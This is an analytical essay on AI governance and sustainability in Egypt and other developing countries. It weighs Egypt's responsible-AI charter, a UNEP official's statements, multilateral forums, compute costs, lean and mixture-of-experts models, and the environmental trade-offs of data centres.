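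AFTE worked from published documents, so it may have missed some consultations. It warns about what the plans could lead to but doesn't document abuses. Its warning about courts still deserves attention. Egyptian courts have already used AI to transcribe judges' decisions, but using it to help decide cases is much riskier.

Besides the EU's AI Act, AFTE cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds Egypt, and a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. These sources weaken an objection that a defender of the government could raise, that AFTE relies mainly on the EU act and so judges Egypt by foreign rules. The resolution calls for AI that is compatible with the African Charter's rights and for adapting imported technology to African contexts, so an African body has already combined two aims that a government might present as conflicting.

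The Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI is the best evidence in the government's favour. In it, the National Council for AI gives people a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. Anyone harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome and get a plain explanation of the factors behind it. Under the charter, humans always keep the final decision. Every government project should also begin with an impact assessment that covers its social effects and whether a solution without AI would be better.

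The Charter also turns Radwan's concerns about imported products into a rule. Foreign companies must train their models on local data, test them before launch, and adhere to "local customs and religious and social traditions and norms". The council does not explain who decides the norms, or what happens when they conflict with somebody's rights. It writes that companies "must" respect the norms, but uses the weaker "should" when it calls for ways to challenge an AI decision.

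The council called the Charter a "soft launch" and expected to review it every year, with a public consultation before each revision, but AFTE could find no information about the consultations or who had taken part.

In 2026 the government added the *Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, which cover public bodies, companies and individuals. They are meant to protect people's rights, match safeguards to the level of risk and prepare institutions for future regulation through self-assessments. They are non-binding. A citizen who loses a benefit because of a faulty AI system can cite the Charter and the guidelines, but neither requires a court to hear the complaint.

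These documents show that local adaptation need not mean weaker rights, since Egypt accepted most of the usual protections on paper. But AFTE is right that people need concrete obligations they can enforce. AFTE reports that the government is drafting an AI bill. That bill will be a better test than either document, especially if it covers the government's own uses of AI.

### "Caution first"

By July 2026 Radwan was putting more emphasis on risk. She told the 21st Century Business Herald that AI could hardly be called helpful if it endangered humanity, so her approach to governance was "caution first, steady progress second". She acknowledged that many governments disagreed and did not want to constrain innovation too much.

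Radwan said some uses of AI should be banned and others supervised more strictly, but she did not name any. She argued that regulators should decide case by case rather than impose blanket rules on the whole industry or on broad sectors. She also wanted governance to move beyond principles to measurable standards, which officials would then refine for regions, sub-regions and sectors.

This is broadly compatible with what she said in 2021, because it still combines a common framework with local adjustment. It also resembles the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses and sorts others by risk. Radwan is now closer on speed to AFTE, which wants Egypt to adopt AI gradually, than to a national strategy that aims for rapid adoption. But she spoke as a UNEP official about AI in general and did not comment on Egypt.

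Measurable standards suit the environmental questions she now works on, such as weighing the resources an AI system uses against its benefits. A regulator can measure how much water a data centre uses, for example. Such standards are much less useful for the questions she raised in 2021, such as whether a hospital's software should recommend palliative care, which measurement can't settle.

Judging each use of AI separately is sensible, because a model that is harmless in a translation app can be dangerous in a courtroom. It also requires a lot of expertise, which many poorer countries don't have. They may find a few simple bans easier to enforce than hundreds of individual judgments. And if regions can refine global rules, a government could argue that a ban on some form of surveillance doesn't suit local conditions. A short list of bans that no region can relax would solve much of this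 problem, and regions could still adjust everything else.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the same interview, Radwan welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched with 29 member states on 16 July 2026. She hoped more countries would join and the UN would take part. She expected members to jointly develop AI systems they could use on a large scale, which would lower costs and make AI development fairer.

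For a small country, this could be more useful than another set of principles. If 20 governments need similar software for clinics, they can share the cost of building it and each adapt it. But the organisation is too new to have a record. Radwan was also speaking to a Chinese newspaper at a Chinese conference, where a UN official had good reason to be polite.

The main doubt is who will control it. In Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*, Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, said China was positioning itself as "an architect of multilateral AI governance". Poorer members could get cheaper technology but still follow rules others wrote. They would have more influence if they could vote on the organisation's standards and budget, and if joining did not commit them to Chinese suppliers.

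### From attendance to influence

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that same month, tested Radwan's argument about a seat at the table. Attendance was high. The head of the ITU said she thought 170 countries had collected their badges, according to the United Nations transcript. But Gabon's digital economy minister, who co-chaired the session that Radwan opened, said that Western culture and values had largely shaped AI, and that middle- and low-income countries could not hope to build it the way the big economies do. He wanted smaller systems adapted to each region, much as Radwan had wanted in Egypt.

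Some of these concerns appear in the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement. One is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Another is that human rights must be considered throughout an AI system's life. The co-chairs also mentioned AI's cultural and linguistic effects, and called for approaches that are "inclusive and interoperable", meaning that national rules should work together without having to be identical.

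This is some influence over the agenda, and it fits Radwan's 2021 position fairly well. But the four points include no funding or deadlines and name no country, so it is hard to attribute any of them to Egypt or to a joint African position. An Egyptian diplomat had already said in 2024 that Egypt and other African countries played active roles in drafting the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Daily News Egypt. Drafting is a larger role than attending, but it does not show which words these countries changed.

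Radwan had a similar experience in Geneva. While opening a session on AI's social, economic, cultural, ethical, linguistic and technical effects, she pointed out that the environment was missing from the list and asked the organisers to put it on the agenda for 2027.

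## Infrastructure, hardware costs and the case for leaner AI

In her Geneva speech, Radwan told delegates that "sustainable AI is also affordable AI," according to the United Nations transcript. She called for efficient infrastructure, renewable energy, reusable hardware and lean models, which need less computing power, energy and training data. She said these are better for the environment, and that countries that "cannot afford waste" need them anyway.

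### Scarce hardware and concentrated skills

Two months earlier she had told Zeng that AI was out of reach for many because hardware was "becoming scarcer and scarcer", fewer and fewer organisations could build the most advanced models, and many of the skills needed were not available in the Global South. She saw the same gap between companies within one country. She said some large firms were buying old nuclear reactors to run data centres off the grid, where nobody could see what they were doing, while governments, charities and scientists who wanted to use AI for the public good could not afford it.

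In July she told the 21st Century Business Herald that high hardware prices were one of the main causes of uneven digital development. She gave no prices or figures for how computing power is distributed in either interview.

Sierra Leone needs almost $7 million, partly from donor countries, for an AI-based climate and weather forecasting system, according to a Climate Home News article reposted by Little Bunker (2025). In the same article, Faith Munyalo, Kenya's contact point on AI, says that most data centres are in developed countries and that Africa lacks the expertise and finance to develop its own AI data systems. The National reported in June 2026 that UN University researchers expect the world's data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. That is nearly three times the combined use of Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria, which together have more than 650 million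 people.

Egypt is better placed than Sierra Leone because it has engineers who can rework a large model, but Karnak still depends on foreign technology.

Hardware prices probably affect who builds frontier models more than who benefits from AI. A clinic that screens eyes needs only modest computing power, but it also needs a camera, a connection and a doctor to act on the result. Radwan did not blame AI pilotitis on hardware either. If the gap also exists between firms, a national computing centre will do little for small companies unless they get time on it and can hire someone who knows how to use it.

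### How leaner models cut costs

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process each token, so one with a tenth of the parameters does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic.

It also needs less memory, and memory is a large part of what makes AI chips expensive. At 16 bits per parameter, a 40-billion-parameter model like Egypt's Karnak fills about 80 gigabytes. Developers can cut that to about 20 gigabytes by compressing the parameters to 4 bits each, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, Horus, which is a tenth of Karnak's size, would take up about 2 gigabytes and could fit on a good phone.

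A mixture-of-experts model saves computation in another way. Its developers split much of the network into blocks called experts and add a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral AI, said such a model can run as little as 5% of its parameters at a time, at a February 2026 session covered in Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026). Qwen3-30B, the Chinese model on which Karnak is built, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

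Radwan described mixture-of-experts models to Zeng as small models specialising in different tasks. That is a little misleading, because the experts are parts of one network and seldom match a recognisable task such as translation. Running only some of them for each token reduces the electricity needed for each answer. But the router may select any expert for the next token, so the operator has to keep them all in memory, and a poor country still needs chips with enough memory for the whole model.

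A model that runs on the user's device avoids the data-centre bill and, once installed, can work without an internet connection. That could help the many workers in developing countries who are offline. But people may have to buy newer phones, which take minerals to make and end up as e-waste. Radwan asked whether a model running on her smartwatch would do less harm than one in a data centre, and left the question open.

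India, France and UNESCO launched the Resilient AI Challenge in February 2026 to get better evidence. Entrants compress the same open base model for a given task, and the organisers run all the entries on shared computers and rank them on accuracy and energy use. The design is fair because no team can look efficient by picking an easier starting point.

### DeepSeek and China's low-cost approach

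Radwan's example of leaner AI is the Chinese company DeepSeek. She asked Zeng whether AI needs giant data centres full of expensive GPUs (the chips that do most of its arithmetic) or whether others could build something like DeepSeek on relatively cheap ones. In July she said China had shown that progress in AI need not be prohibitively expensive. She recommended cheaper hardware, lightweight models and less training data.

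The best-known training cost figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. The company estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek points out, and it is not what the company paid for its chips or staff. It is roughly what the last step would cost a team that already knew how to do everything else. That is still not far below the sum Sierra Leone needs for its forecasting system. DeepSeek's open release of the model matters more to a government in that position, because others can adapt the model without paying for the training.

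Radwan made both statements in Shanghai, where UNEP works with Fudan University on a project about AI and cities, so politeness may again have influenced what she said. Compliments aside, her point about cost is still fairly sound, because developers elsewhere use the same methods. At the February session, Google's James Manyika said the industry had moved away from counting parameters and towards mixture-of-experts designs.

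### The balance equation

Radwan judges whether an AI system is sustainable using what she calls a balance equation. She weighs the electricity, water and critical minerals the system uses and the e-waste it leaves behind against its economic, social and environmental benefits. In her July statement, she wrote that AI is not genuinely sustainable until both sides can be quantified and the benefits at least match the resource use and waste.

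She applies the test to each use separately. Using AI to find new fossil fuels and using it to support renewable energy have very different costs and benefits, even if the software is similar. UNEP had already expressed the general idea in a speech introducing its note on AI's environmental impacts, which called for attention to those impacts "so that the costs do not outweigh the benefits".

The equation works best when both sides are measured in the same unit. Egypt's planned irrigation tool would use some water, mainly to cool computers and generate their electricity, and could save water on farms, so an official could subtract the water used from the water saved. A similar comparison is possible for electricity in India, where Abhishek Singh of the country's AI mission said AI had helped cut transmission and distribution losses by 10 to 15%. UNEP's methane observatory uses AI to spot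 unusual plumes and warn governments. Analysts could convert both sides into greenhouse gas emissions, but they would have to count only the leaks that somebody then repaired.

For most uses, it is harder to weigh the benefits against the resources consumed, because the two have no common unit. An AI tutor, for example, uses electricity and may make children better at mathematics. Economists can put a price on both, but the price depends on judgments that people will dispute, such as how much more a litre of water is worth in Egypt than in Norway. If one general-purpose model serves a tutor, a hospital and a maker of entertainment videos, somebody also has to decide what share of the resources used to train it to attribute to each.

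The benefits could also outweigh the harms for the world as a whole even as a mining district loses its water. In its report on 2025 to a UN commission, UNEP wrote that developing countries often suffer disproportionate harm from mining and e-waste while getting fewer of the benefits of digital technology. Radwan has not said whose harms and benefits should count.

Even electricity, the simplest cost, is hard to estimate. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Financing the Future* (2025) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 460 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 2% of world demand, and could use more than twice that by 2026. Climate Home News puts their share at 1.5% in 2024, and in the UN University forecast their use does not reach double the 2022 figure until 2030. Data centres did not shrink between 2022 and 2024, so these estimates probably cover different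 things.

Radwan accepts much of this. In February 2025 she told UNRIC that there were no agreed standards for what to measure, how to measure it or what level of impact was acceptable. At the Paris summit that month, UNEP, France and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, partly to work on such standards. A year later the coalition had grown from about 90 partners to more than 220 and had published a second version of a common approach to standards with the ITU and other standards bodies. But in July 2026 Radwan still said that common standards and comparable data were missing.

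She proposes starting with specific problems that people can measure and control, and building a broader framework out of many small ones. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but regulators may measure what is easy, such as electricity use, and neglect the slower damage she described to Zeng, where years of pumping water lead to drought and the loss of local wildlife.

Better data from companies would help more than a better formula. In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on every major AI company to publish its carbon, water and land footprints and to power all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030, but he has no power to make companies comply. Renewables now supply about 27% of data centres' electricity and coal about 30%, according to IEA figures cited in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026).

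### What the Environment Assembly agreed

Radwan often cites a resolution on AI and the environment that the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, adopted on 12 December 2025. Kenya, which proposed it, was a founding member of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, according to the Coalition's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*. Sara Elkhouly, an Egyptian, co-chaired the group that negotiated the resolution.

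The Assembly encouraged states to improve their environmental data, help developing countries strengthen their public data systems, and form partnerships to pay for AI capacity. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), it also asked UNEP to do three things if it has the resources:

- use AI in its own work, with human oversight;
- explore AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, and publish an information report on them;
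- help countries exchange knowledge and practical examples, on a voluntary basis.

Earlier drafts of the resolution covered AI systems "across their lifecycle", from mining to disposal, and mentioned water and energy use, but the final text omits all of this. Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the EU supported the lifecycle wording, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted it removed, Climate Home News reports. A dispute over funding also nearly blocked the resolution. Saudi Arabia and Iran wanted the money to come mainly from developed countries, while the UK and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. The compromise does not oblige rich countries to pay.

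So the Assembly removed the items that Radwan weighs against AI's benefits. UNEP can still study them, and the Council of the European Union's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025) describes the text as less ambitious than the proposal but still a clear mandate. Radwan overstated the agreement when she said in July that every member state had endorsed the text. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the US had dissociated itself from all of the session's resolutions.

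In Geneva she said UNEP was taking the mandate forward and invited others to help, but she gave no date for the report. The Assembly does not meet again until December 2027. Other forums have been moving faster. The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, launched at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, is meant to set "concrete commitments" on making AI part of the climate solution, according to Sustainability Online's *Framework launched to 'make AI part of the climate solution'* (2026).

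### Build, rent or use less

A government that is short of computing power could also pay for its own computing centre or rent capacity abroad.

A national centre gives a country the most control. Sensitive records can stay in the country, and a foreign supplier cannot cut off access overnight. The idea is also popular. In a Public First poll reported by The National, 74% of Nigerians and 65% of Indians supported building more data centres, compared with 26% of Americans. But the chips become outdated quickly, and a half-empty centre wastes most of the money. The UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre warns that data centres in emerging economies could overwhelm weak power systems, raise costs and take electricity from other essential uses. It recommends efficient cooling, retrofits and sharing the financial risk, for example through blended finance, which combines public and private money.

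Conditions vary a lot between countries. Kenya's technology envoy said at the February session that the country already gets about 95% of its power from renewable sources, so it could host data centres with fairly low emissions. He also said no country can sensibly control every layer of AI, and that each has to choose what to build and what to get through cooperation.

Renting is cheaper at first and suits training, which a team does occasionally and can do almost anywhere. Mistral, for example, trains models in France and Sweden because they have low-carbon electricity. But the bill usually comes in foreign currency, and the provider can raise its prices. A court or tax office may also be unable to send its records abroad.

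Leaner AI lowers costs in both cases, so it works better as a first step than as an alternative to them. A country like Egypt could reasonably adapt an open model on rented machines, then run the compressed version domestically for services that handle sensitive data. It would need a big national centre only once those services had enough users to keep it busy. Singh gave a similar rationale for India, saying it is not pursuing trillion-parameter models because the cost of each answer matters when taxpayers are funding a service for hundreds of millions of people.

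### Does efficiency narrow the divide?

More efficient methods make a given level of AI ability cheaper, but the leading companies use the same methods and have far more hardware. They can use the savings to build a stronger model or to run it longer on each problem. Radwan expected as early as February 2025 that "reasoning" models would use much more energy when answering.

How much this matters depends on the task. Once an eye-screening system is accurate enough, a better frontier model adds little, so a poor country with a cheap system has caught up on that task. In scientific research or software, where firms compete on quality, a country with last year's model can fall further behind even as its own tools improve. Lean models are likely to narrow the gap in public services but leave most of it in place in these competitive fields.

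Cheaper AI may also raise total consumption. Radwan acknowledged this in Geneva when she warned of "the rebound effects of using AI everywhere simply because we can". If each answer takes a fifth of the electricity but people ask for ten times as many, total use doubles. According to St. John, a UN report in June 2026 projected that AI's energy use, water use and pollution would double in four years. Efficiency has not been enough to stop the growth, but this doesn't prove a rebound, since demand might have grown anyway.

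Some of that increase is welcome in poorer countries, because it comes from people who could not afford AI before. But the balance equation judges each use separately, so every use could pass while the total still drains a river or keeps a coal plant open. Governments would also need to limit the total, for example by capping how much water data centres may take from one area.

Relying on China for cheap AI has its own risks, which differ between models and hardware. A country that has downloaded an open model can keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new ones. Egypt would still have Karnak if Alibaba closed its future models, though Karnak would slowly fall behind. An adapted model may also keep its original developer's choices about data and sensitive subjects. Radwan made a similar complaint in 2021 about products from multinationals.

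Hardware makes a buyer more dependent on its supplier, because the buyer needs spare parts, software updates and eventually replacements. DeepSeek faced this problem itself when it trained V3 on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose sales to China the US government restricts. Chinese suppliers give poorer countries an alternative to American ones, which should improve those countries' bargaining position. To keep that advantage, a government would have to make sure its systems can run on either Chinese or American chips, and pay for the extra engineering before it signs a contract.
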